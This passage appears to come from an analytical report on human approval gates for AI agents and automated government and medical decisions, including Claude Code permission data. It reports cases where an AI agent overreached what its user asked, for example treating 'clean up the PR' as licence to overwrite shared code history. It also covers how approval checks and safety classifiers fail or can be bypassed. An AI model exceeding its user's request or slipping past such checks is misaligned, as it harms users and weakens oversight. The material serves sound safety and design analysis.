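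Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) 2.14.0 lost approvals in a different way. In three tasks, the agent proposed two cancellations at once. In every task and with every model, only one cancellation went through if the person approved both in one reply, but both went through if the person sent separate replies. Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools* labels the feature experimental and tells developers to match each reply to the identifier of its request. The same fault at a promotion gate could affect any screen with an "approve all" button. Two other frameworks, LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK, lost no approvals in similar tests, so the fault isn't inevitable.

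*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) reports a problem that qualifies CrewAI's clean record on refusals. In all five framework implementations that pause for approval before an action, a neighbouring action could run while the person was still deciding, so a refusal came too late to stop it. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs on tasks chosen to trigger it, but the conditions for it were rare on ordinary benchmark tasks.

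A framework can also misread a decision before acting on it. According to CrewAI's *Human Feedback in Flows*, developers can let reviewers answer in their own words and have a language model sort the answer into an outcome such as "approved" or "rejected". The model could then sort "Fine, but leave out client meetings" into "approved" and lose the condition. Developers can also set an outcome for an empty reply. The documentation recommends a safe default, but one of its examples uses "approved".

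Another optional CrewAI setting has a model turn reviewers' comments into general lessons, store them and apply them to later drafts before a person sees those drafts. The documentation describes no separate approval for these lessons. A comment on one article can therefore lead the system to adopt a lesson that the reviewer never considered. Deng and colleagues didn't test this setting.

### Workflows that ignore the answer

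n8n is a platform on which people build automations by connecting blocks such as "read email", "ask a model" and "wait for approval". Deng and colleagues selected 100 public n8n workflows and could make a fair comparison in 59. They ran the original steps after the approval point with both answers, intercepting the outside services so that nothing real happened.

Reject stopped the protected effect in 55 of the 59, but the effect went ahead in the other four. Three of these sent a customer reply, queued a video for production or published a social media post without checking which answer the person had given. The fourth followed its rejection branch correctly, but that branch wrote "Approved" in the status field. Changing that word to "Pending" fixed it.

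All four had a visible approval step, so an inspector looking for one would have passed them. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks a workflow's diagram without running it. Its basic test checks only whether the diagram contains a human step. A stricter option checks that every path to a sensitive tool goes through one. A workflow that waits for an answer and then proceeds whatever the answer is can pass even the stricter test. Running the workflow once with an approval and once with a refusal would reveal the fault.

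Four in 59 is 6.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.7 to 16.2. The researchers looked for workflows with approval paths they could interpret, so this isn't an estimate for n8n as a whole. Such paths are unusual. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) found a human step between a model and an external action in 167 of 6,003 public n8n workflows. Even that count includes workflows where another path bypasses the human step.

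### Approvals that go stale

A valid approval can become invalid before the system uses it. Deng and colleagues tested this with banking tools in the framework Agno 3.1.12. A person approved a transfer on condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account. Before the agent resumed, another authorised payment reduced the balance enough that the transfer would break the condition. The transfer still went through in all four approved cases with each of the three models.

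Withdrawing an approval failed too. In another four cases, the person sent a new message cancelling one transfer and approving a different one. Each time, the framework carried out the old transfer before the agent processed the message. Four cases is a small sample, and the researchers had to adapt the procedure for two of the models.

Suppose the appointment assistant's owner approves this rule: "Move internal meetings of up to an hour, as long as nobody from outside is attending." On Monday evening, the assistant finds a clash, sees that Tuesday's design review has no outside guests, and plans to move the review. Overnight, a colleague invites a client to it. If the assistant relies on Monday's check, it will move a meeting the approval doesn't cover.

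An approved rule can go stale at every use, whereas a single approved act can do so only once. If each use carries a 2 per cent chance of such a change, fifty uses will include one wrong move on average. That move loses 100 minutes, while the other 49 save 98 in total, so the rule would lose 2 minutes overall even though it was entirely right when the owner approved it.

Cancelling a move whenever anything about the meeting has changed would be safer but would also block many harmless moves. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured this with 16 database operations, including one that promotes a data snapshot for wider use. They changed the data just before each operation took effect. Some changes were harmless, such as adding an audit note to the snapshot, and others were not, such as the snapshot failing validation.

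One check blocked the operation if the record's version number had changed, and another tested the actual conditions. Both prevented every harmful operation that the stated conditions covered, but the version check also blocked 80 per cent of the harmless cases, while the condition check blocked none. The condition check missed all five hazards that nobody had written into it, including an expired approval. The version check caught three of these because they had changed the record.

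A version check would cancel the design review's move if someone attached an agenda, while a condition check would cancel it only if the client was involved. Neither would help if the owner's new manager wanted to be consulted about every move, because the meeting's record would not show this. The condition check should at least cover whether the rule has expired or the owner has withdrawn it.

An agent also needs to know why an operation was blocked. In a test with small open-weight models, agents tried the unsafe operation again in 48.2 per cent of cases when they learned only that the version had changed and saw possibly outdated data, compared with 1.6 per cent when they learned which condition had failed and saw the current value.

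*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting such checks in one trusted component, which alone holds the password or key needed for the action and checks the approval at the moment of acting. A log entry that reads "Alice approved" isn't enough, because it doesn't identify what she saw or which rules applied. Each reuse of an earlier decision needs a new record tied to the current case. The researchers reconstructed such records from 271,035 past cases but didn't run the design as a live approval system. The design fails if the agent can reach the key, as when the appointment assistant can write to the calendar directly.

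### Checks for a promotion gate

Deng and colleagues tested approvals of single acts on specific software versions. They never asked anyone to approve a standing rule, so the checks below are an inference from their results and the related experiments.

| Check | For the appointment rule | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Decide both ways from one saved state | Approve the rule in one copy of the assistant, refuse it in another, then create the same clash in both | The system ignores the answer |
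| Answer two proposals together | Approve a rule for internal meetings and refuse one for client meetings in a single reply | The system loses or swaps a decision |
| Interrupt the gate | Restart the assistant between the proposal and the answer | The system saves an approval but never applies it |
| Change the facts after approval | Just before two planned moves, add a client to one meeting and an agenda to the other | The system uses a stale approval, or blocks harmless changes |
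| Withdraw the rule during use | Switch the rule off while a move is waiting | The move goes ahead without permission |
| List everything that changed | Compare the calendar, memory and instructions before and after approval | Other changes came in with the approved one |

The last check matters because an approved change can succeed and still have side effects. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an approved invoice update that also makes the database create a notification nobody approved. The paper's system, EffectMatch, compares a list of the lasting changes with a list of the approved ones, and doesn't let the agent supply either. On 206 business tasks, it let every correct run through and blocked every incorrect change tested. With the appointment rule, a background process might read the new entry and add "flexible about meetings" to the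 owner's general profile, which would go well beyond what was approved.

Tests of rules also must run longer than tests of single acts. The shop conversations lasted at most 18 turns, but a refused rule can return later, as the deleted itinerary did in Pei and colleagues' health assistant. A tester should create another clash after the next background memory update. If the rule was approved, the tester should create one more after it expires, to check that the assistant goes back to asking.

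## What deployed systems have shown

Usage records from Claude Code show how approvers behave in their own work rather than in tests. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic put that figure at 97 per cent, while users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented.

Anthropic takes the 97 per cent as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex. That fits the experiment in which paid testers refused only 14 per cent of dangerous commands, but an approval rate can't establish it. In the symbols of the gate formula, the share of prompts that users reject is

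pd + (1 − p)f.

Two groups of users can have the same approval rate even if one stops more than six times as many bad commands as the other. If 1 per cent of commands are bad, careful users who catch 90 per cent of them and wrongly refuse 2.1 per cent of the good ones would reject about 3 per cent of all commands. So would users who catch 14 per cent of the bad commands and wrongly refuse 2.9 per cent of the good ones.

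The rise from 93 to 97 per cent is hard to interpret too. Anthropic doesn't explain it, and may have counted differently the second time. More and more users had been exempting routine commands from prompts, so the remaining prompts should have been riskier on average, and attentive users would have rejected a larger share of them. Better models would have led to fewer rejections, because they propose fewer bad commands.

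### Why people reject plans more often

Users see a plan before the work begins, when it is still easy to change course. A permission prompt interrupts a task the user wants finished, and a refusal may leave it half done. Plans are also written in ordinary language about the user's goal, while a prompt may show a shell command the user would have to decode. Because one plan governs many later steps, reading it carefully saves time.

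A rejection can also mean different things for plans and single commands. Someone who likes most of a plan may reject it to get one step changed, so part of the gap between 39 and 3 per cent probably reflects differences of taste. Plans may also be wrong more often than single commands.

Users could scrutinize a proposed rule as closely as a plan if a designer writes it in plain words and presents it between tasks. The appointment assistant could propose its rule on a quiet Friday afternoon, with a button for changing the rule's scope. If it asks "Always do this?" while the owner is fixing a scheduling clash just before a meeting, the owner will probably treat the question like any other permission prompt.

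### How single approvals become standing permissions

Claude Code offers a "don't ask again" option on its prompts. A user who chooses it approves the command on the screen and also permits similar commands in future, after seeing only one example of what that permission covers. One click therefore gives both action approval and something close to a promotion.

Users can also write such permissions into a settings file as allow-rules. Anthropic reports these shares, the first as of June 2026:

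| Form of standing permission | Reported share |
|---|---|
| Wrote an allow-rule for shell commands by hand | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Chose "don't ask again" for shell commands, or used the mode that skips all prompts | 62% of users |
| Started in the mode that skips all prompts | 25% of interactive sessions |

The share of users with a handwritten rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent allow any shell command and another 43 per cent allow any program in a language such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere, so a rule that allows all of them permits almost anything. It isn't clear whether the percentages are of all users or only those with a rule.

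Approvers can't refuse commands that standing permissions allow to run without a prompt. If those permissions covered half of all dangerous commands, someone who refuses 14 per cent of the dangerous commands they see would stop only 7 per cent overall. Approval rates don't reflect this because they include only the prompts that people still get.

Claude Code's auto mode suspends any of these permission rules that it recognises as broad enough to allow arbitrary code to run, and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. The broad rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user leaves auto mode. This is a sensible way to handle permissions that people gave too freely, although a list of known broad rules will always miss some.

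Classifiers can also interpret an approval too broadly. In Anthropic's test of an early version of auto mode, the classifier let through 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For instance, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. In other cases it relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar act. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. The sample also omits acts that nobody noticed, since it includes only those that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards.

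The same version wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. Its fast first check wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent, and a slower second check, which reasons about whatever the first one flags, cleared most of those. Neither check sees what Claude writes about its own reasons, so Claude can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. When the developers let the classifier read Claude's messages and the output of its tools, it did worse on the cases of overreach. A human approver may be persuaded in the same way, which is a reason for a promotion gate to show the source messages before the model's argument for the rule.

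### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions with manual approval to real sessions in auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and only from accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data. A model scored each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained harm that was comparable in severity to deleting rows from a live database and that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. The share in auto mode was 2.4 per cent, and auto mode had the lower share at every level of severity.

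Users chose their own mode, so the comparison doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the payroll company Gusto describes switching out of auto mode to work on live infrastructure and checking each step by hand. If many users do this, serious accidents will be more common in manual sessions simply because more of those sessions involve systems where a serious accident is possible.

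Looking only at flagged sessions can also make one mode look safer when it isn't. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto sessions, including all the harmful ones, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be 6.3 per cent in manual mode and 2.4 per cent in auto mode. Auto sessions might well be flagged more often, since Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in that mode. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of sessions used to calculate either percentage.

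Even a real difference might have little to do with how carefully people read prompts. Broad allow-rules apply in manual mode but not in auto mode, so some of the harm in "manually approved" sessions may have come from commands nobody saw at the time. To separate these explanations, Anthropic could randomly assign new users to a mode and count harm in all their sessions, flagged or not.

### What other companies report

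Few other companies have published comparable figures. The best available are in the customer accounts that Vorwerck collected for Anthropic. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, built his own gate. A small model approved about 90 per cent of actions automatically and sent the rest to a person over the company's chat system. At Gusto, about 10 per cent of session transcripts since mid-May 2026 included an action that auto mode had blocked. Gusto sees this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but the figure doesn't show how many blocks were right or how many dangerous actions got through.

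The accounts are more informative about which decisions people keep for themselves. The Nuro engineer uses auto mode for all his own coding, but reads each review of a colleague's code before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. All three companies chose to be interviewed for their supplier's website, so they can't represent users in general. Still, these exceptions fit the argument that owners may want to make some decisions themselves even when the assistant is competent. Moving an appointment also means writing to other people, so these two users would probably want to approve it themselves.

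### Robodebt: silence as approval

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used inferences about people's incomes to claim and collect debts from them. The inferences came from ordinary arithmetic rather than a language model. The Department of Human Services took the tax office's figure for what each person had earned in a year or other period of employment, divided it evenly across the fortnights in that period, and compared the average with what the person had reported while receiving benefits. If the average was higher, the system inferred that the person had under-reported their income and owed money.

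Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging gives them A$1,000 in every fortnight, so they appear to have hidden A$13,000. In the terms of *Workflow as Knowledge*, dividing by 26 is a derivation that anyone can check, while the claim that the person earned A$1,000 each fortnight is an inference, and that inference was nearly always wrong. An analysis for the royal commission that later investigated the scheme, described in Austaxpolicy, found that among benefit recipients with earnings, fewer than 3 per cent of those on youth payments and 5 to 10 per cent of those on parenting payments had a stable income over the year.

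The department had compared tax and benefit records for years before this. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) explains that the comparison found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and officers investigated the 20,000 that looked most serious. An officer would ask the person for payslips and, if necessary, use legal powers to get pay records from the employer. Officers could average a yearly figure only after trying every other means. Until 2015, then, a discrepancy was close to a display-only output. Officers used it to decide which files to open, but it couldn't create a debt.

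Under the new scheme, the department planned about 783,000 interventions in one year. It stopped asking employers for records and left recipients to disprove the inference, sometimes with five-year-old payslips. If someone didn't reply, the system applied the average and issued a debt. In a 2015 pilot, only 40 per cent of people made contact after the first letter, and half of those went ahead with the tax office's figures. At those rates, about one person in five supplied anything that could have corrected the inference.

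Glenn, then the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, investigated individual complaints. The debts in these six cases fell sharply after reassessment:

| Person | First debt | After reassessment | How the inference got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms B | A$1,442 | A$268 | The letters went to her parents' address |
| Ms G | A$2,914 | A$610 | The letters went to an online account she used only for Medicare |
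| Ms D | A$2,203 | A$332 | She had payslips but couldn't work out how to enter fortnightly pay |
| Mr S | A$3,777 | A$0 | He confirmed a yearly figure, which was correct |
| Ms C | A$4,386 | A$508 | She agreed with the totals but couldn't find how to correct the fortnights |
| Ms H | A$5,875 | A$0 | Tax records showed a full year in a job she had left in November |

These people had complained, so their debts were probably less accurate than most. How Mr S's debt arose matters more than its size. The system asked him to confirm a fact, then used his answer to support an inference he hadn't seen. The appointment assistant would do the same if it asked, "Did you say that Thursday or Friday works?" and treated a yes as permission to move meetings.

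Having a person involved didn't necessarily help. From July 2015, before the online system was ready, officers handled 100,000 cases by hand under the new approach. If the recipient didn't reply, the officer calculated the debt by averaging, as the software later did. An officer who has to apply the same rule as the software can catch arithmetic mistakes, but not a flaw in the rule.

### A proposal that hid the change

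Ministers also had to approve the scheme as a whole, and their decision is the closest thing in this history to a promotion gate. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the royal commission's overview. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which based benefits on actual fortnightly income. A document for ministers in February 2015 noted that the plan would need new legislation. By March, the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging. It stated that no legislation was needed and that the way the department assessed income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

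The proposal therefore left out the exact change in behaviour and the strongest evidence against it, two of the things an approver needs most. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the submission. Ministers could still have asked how the department would calculate so many debts so cheaply. But an approver who relies on the proposer's account is in a weak position, whether the proposer is a department or a model.

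### How the error came out

The department began sending 20,000 notices a week in September 2016. By the end of the year, newspapers had run many stories about people with plainly wrong debts, some of whom had first heard of the debts from debt collectors. The scheme still ran for almost three more years.

One reason was that the available statistics looked reassuring. About 20 per cent of the people who received a letter were found to owe nothing, much the same as under the old process. Glenn objected to calling this an error rate, and he was right that it counted letters rather than mistaken debts. But the other 80 per cent included everyone who hadn't replied, and the system treated their silence as confirming the debt. The figure could therefore have stayed at 20 per cent however inaccurate those debts were.

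Glenn's 2017 report concluded that the debts were accurate given the information the department had. He found that nobody had modelled how many debts were too high or too low, and suggested testing a sizeable sample. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was sound. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a second official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during Glenn's investigation. The Commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated.

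Individual appeals didn't stop the scheme either. According to the overview in the Tasmanian Times, tribunal members set aside some debts because income averaging couldn't prove them. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The practice ended in November 2019, only after two Federal Court cases that year and advice from the government's Solicitor-General.

Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These figures don't give an error rate, because some people did owe money and an unlawful calculation could occasionally give the right amount.

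The government promised refunds in 2020 and paid a settlement of A$112 million in 2021. After the royal commission uncovered new documents, the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, and Beach approved the new settlement in June 2026. It includes people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a debt had contributed to the death. The administrators expect to finish paying individually assessed claims in July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

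The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended changing the approval step so that every new policy proposal states whether it needs new legislation, and any legal advice on that question goes to Cabinet ministers with the proposal. For the appointment rule, this would require the assistant to attach the message in which the owner complained about a moved lunch, rather than replace it with a summary.

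### MiDAS: findings of fraud without a person

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to look for claimants who had misreported their earnings, decide that they had committed fraud, and set penalties. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state later reviewed some of these cases and found that the fraud finding was wrong in 93 per cent of those it reviewed.

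The system ran for nearly two years without active human oversight, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. Records that the Detroit Free Press obtained under a freedom of information law also pointed to a fault in importing data, so the system often accused people without all the information it needed. Missing data can make a conclusion badly wrong even if every rule works as designed, because the software treats a missing record as if there were nothing to find.

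The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped using a computer to decide fraud cases without staff involvement in August 2015. In 2016 it reviewed more than 20,000 cases decided that way, then turned to about 28,000 in which the computer had identified the person but staff had played some part. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives interim results for the second group: it had reversed its decision in 6,872 of the 14,454 cases reviewed by then, or 47.5 per cent.

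The cases that reached staff probably differed from the start, perhaps because more of those claimants had answered the agency's questions, so the figures are not good evidence that staff involvement halved the error rate. If both groups had started with the same mix of 93 false findings and 7 true ones in every hundred, staff would have had to stop about 87 of the false findings and none of the true ones to bring the false share down to 47.5 per cent. No group of approvers in the experiments did that well.

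The 47.5 per cent error rate is better evidence that some staff involvement isn't enough, because a person had taken part in these findings. In 72 per cent of the reversals, the agency had averaged people's quarterly wages across the weeks, so someone who worked for the first four weeks of a quarter and then claimed benefits would seem to have earned money in every week. Robodebt used the same inference, and in both places it was applied by both people and machines.

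Journalists, lawsuits and auditors helped expose the problem. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that in April 2016 the state's Auditor General found that the agency needed to better explain to people why it was accusing them of fraud. Without an explanation, an innocent person has little to contest, so fewer errors come to light.

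By August 2017, the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million class action settlement for about 3,000 people, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024). The group was so small partly because the state's Supreme Court had limited the class in 2019 to people from whom the agency first took money on or after 9 March 2015, which excluded many of those accused earlier (State of Michigan, *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud*, 2022). The agency's director, Dale (2023), described replacing the system for $78 million.

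### Automatic release in medical laboratories

Medical laboratories show that a system can act on results without a person reading each one, while people stay in charge of the rules. Under a practice called autoverification, software checks each test result before it goes to the doctor. The checks may cover whether the value is within the instrument's measurable range, whether the sample shows signs of damage, and whether the value has changed implausibly since the patient's last test. The software releases results that pass every check and holds the rest for staff.

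Laboratory staff approve the rules rather than each result. They test the rules before switching them on, often by running cases with known answers, and test them again periodically and after changes. This is close to a promotion gate for rules with exact conditions. A laboratory can also repeat a doubtful measurement, whereas the appointment assistant has no reference value for checking the owner's attitude to a future meeting.

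The most important difference from Robodebt is that a laboratory's software holds the result when information is missing. Robodebt filled the gap with an average and acted on it, which is like reporting a patient's potassium level today as the mean of last year's tests. Robodebt's designers could have followed the laboratory's approach by automatically closing cases in which pay records explained the discrepancy and leaving the rest for an officer.

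The share of results that a laboratory releases automatically is a measure of work saved, not of safety, because a laboratory could reach 100 per cent by removing every check. To find the error rate, staff have to recheck a sample of the results that the software released, including ones nobody questioned.

### What selected cases can show

Robodebt and MiDAS are well documented because they failed badly enough to bring inquiries and lawsuits. Government agencies run many other automated systems, but the ones that work are rarely investigated. Reports from laboratories and Anthropic's customers have the opposite bias, since organisations prefer to describe what went well. Neither kind of case can show how often automation without a human check goes wrong, however many are collected.

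A single case can still disprove a claim that is supposed to hold everywhere, however the case was chosen. Most people in the Robodebt pilot never responded, which contradicts some designers' assumption that people will object if an inference about them is wrong. Officers and caseworkers also applied averaging for years, even though other designers assume that someone in the process will notice a bad rule.

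Cases are much weaker evidence about causes. Both benefit systems lacked proper individual checks, but they also used a poor inference, gave people little explanation and reversed the burden of proof. Robodebt also had an unlawful basis. With so many faults, nobody can tell how much harm a careful reviewer would have prevented, and a better inference might have prevented more than a reviewer would.

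Michigan's review came closest to a measurement, because the agency re-examined fraud findings whether or not the person had complained. Because the review covered only findings of fraud, it could show how many accusations were false, but not how many accusations the staff had stopped beforehand or how many frauds the system had missed. To calculate a catch rate, the agency would also have needed a record of every accusation its staff refused.

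## Where law separates displaying from acting

Laws on automated systems often treat a system that advises a person more leniently than one that decides. Courts and regulators must therefore distinguish advice from decisions, and they can rarely rely on a company's own label to do so. Under EU data protection law, the distinction depends on how people use the output. Under US medical-device law, it depends on whether the software gives clinicians what they need to check its advice. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of certain systems whether they advise or decide.

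### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

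The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered who makes such a decision in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely a person is to repay a loan and supplies the score to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. It told her the score and the general method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

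The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to grant, refuse or end a contract. It had two main reasons. First, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases" (quoted by the barristers' chambers Cloisters in *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*). Second, treating the score as a mere "preparatory act" would create a way around Article 22 (quoted by Law360 in *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*). People subject to an automated decision are entitled to meaningful information about its logic. If only the bank counted as making the decision, applicants would have to ask the bank, which generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores, and SCHUFA would not have to give them that information.

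Labelling the score "for information only" would not have helped SCHUFA, because the court looked at what lenders did with it. The ruling depends on that factual finding, as the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. The same score could count as a decision at a bank that follows it almost automatically, but only as information at one that weighs it against payslips. A vendor can't guarantee that an output stays advisory, since its customers may come to apply it by habit.

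Frequent agreement with a score doesn't prove heavy reliance on it. If the scores were accurate, bank staff who examined every file carefully would also refuse nearly everyone with a poor score. To tell careful agreement from habit, somebody has to look at what the staff did when the score was wrong.

The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. According to the law firm Bristows, in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, it therefore applies even if nobody invokes it, so a company can't rely on people's silence as Robodebt did. According to the law firm Michalsons, the court left the German judges to decide whether a national exemption allows credit scoring based solely on an automated decision. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make clear that a company may use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

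### What makes human involvement meaningful

A company can avoid Article 22 by having a person make the decision, so regulators have had to say how much that person must do. The EU's data protection authorities did so in their guidelines on automated decisions and profiling, finalised in 2018. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome, and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies an automatically generated profile, with no actual influence on the result, doesn't count as human involvement. The company should also record in its data protection impact assessment how much a person is involved and at what stage.

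By this standard, the officers who averaged incomes by hand under Robodebt did not count as a human check, because they had to apply the same formula as the software. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts this standard into law by treating a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it.

Courts can ask for evidence of meaningful human review. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over alleged fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court still treated the deactivations as automated decisions because Uber hadn't shown that the employees' part was much more than symbolic.

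Article 22 therefore requires more than a human step, but it does not require proof that the step catches errors. A reviewer could have full authority, proper training and access to every document, and still refuse only 14 per cent of bad proposals. The legal test is whether the reviewer can change the result and takes a real part in the decision. A company would have to measure separately how often the reviewer is right.

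### Advice that a clinician can check

In the United States, some software that advises clinicians isn't legally a medical device, which frees it from the review that devices may need before sale. Congress created the exemption in 2016, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets it in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version dates from 29 January. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

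- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The last criterion is the most relevant to a promotion gate. The FDA recommends that software meet it by explaining in plain language what the software is for, what data it needs, how its developers built and validated it, and how it applied its logic to this patient. The output should flag missing or corrupted data, the kind of gap that contributed to MiDAS's false accusations. It should also put the most important information first, since a clinician can't check a recommendation buried in detail.

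Even with all this information, the software fails the criterion if the decision is urgent, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review it. The FDA justifies this partly by citing automation bias, which it says increases under time pressure. It says the bias causes errors when people follow wrong advice or fail to act because the system didn't prompt them.

The guidance gives pairs of examples in which a small change in purpose or input changes the FDA's approach:

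| Use | FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules | FDA keeps its oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk of an event in the next 24 hours |
| Back pain | Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute pain after an injury |
| Lung transplants | Estimates mortality after 90 days and a year, to help plan the operation | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation |
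| Radiology | Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Analyses the image itself |

Every program in the table displays something to a clinician, and none treats a patient by itself, so the FDA's boundary isn't the one between displaying and acting. In the first three rows, the boundary depends on whether the clinician has time to disagree.

The boundary is still vague. In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the law firm Covington notes that the FDA moved the limit on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth without defining "time critical".

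The test also concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible, while the SCHUFA judgment depended on what lenders did. A hospital's software could display every explanation without its clinicians ever reading them. The FDA says only that developers "may need" to test usability in some cases, so the guidance doesn't generally require proof that clinicians review the basis for a recommendation or catch bad ones. In the emissions experiment, people missed most of the figures that broke definitions shown on their screens. The guidance isn't binding, and a developer may satisfy the criterion in another way.

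### Approving a class of changes in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, so a device whose model retrains every month would need repeated reviews. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission.

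The FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled devices, first finalised in December 2024, recommends that each plan have three parts. The first describes the planned modifications, including whether they will be automatic or manual and whether they will be the same at every site. The second is a protocol covering the data, retraining, performance tests and acceptance criteria, and how updates reach users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. If a modification fails its tests, the manufacturer should record the failure and leave the device unchanged. All changes must stay within the device's intended use.

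For example, a company might plan to retrain its program for finding lung nodules whenever hospitals adopt a new scanner. The plan could require the new version to find at least as many nodules as the old one on a fixed set of scans, with no more false alarms. A later change that let the program rule out cancer by itself would fall outside the plan and need its own review.

With a plan like this, the reviewer approves a rule about future promotions, examining once the limits and tests that will govern them all instead of approving each change. Nobody then reviews the individual changes, so a side effect that the tests don't measure would get through, even though a person reading the eleventh change might have noticed it.

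With repeated attempts, a bad change can get past a plan's tests, just as it can get past a human approver. A reviewer should therefore ask how many attempts the plan allows and whether each one is tested on new cases.

The appointment assistant's owner could approve a plan too: "You may add another kind of internal meeting to the rule after I've accepted 149 proposed moves of that kind without refusing any." That many error-free cases would support the 98 per cent threshold. A maker of scan-reading software can collect 149 cases with known answers in a week or two, but one owner may take years to judge that many proposed moves. Plans therefore work better for changes that a developer can test on plentiful data than for inferred preferences.

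These plans require evidence that each change works before it takes effect, which goes beyond Article 22 and the decision-support guidance. But that evidence is about the software. Because the plan removes the human decision on each change, there are no reviewer decisions from which to measure how often people catch bad changes, and the safety of every later change depends on how well the original reviewers chose the tests.

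### Human oversight and logs in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its main duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit, public benefits and policing. A personal calendar assistant wouldn't normally be one. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review, stand-alone systems in the listed areas must now comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and AI in products such as medical devices and machinery must comply from 2 August 2028. The delay covers chapter III, sections 1 to 3 of the Act, according to Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Those sections include Articles 12 and 14, so neither article is binding as of December 2026.

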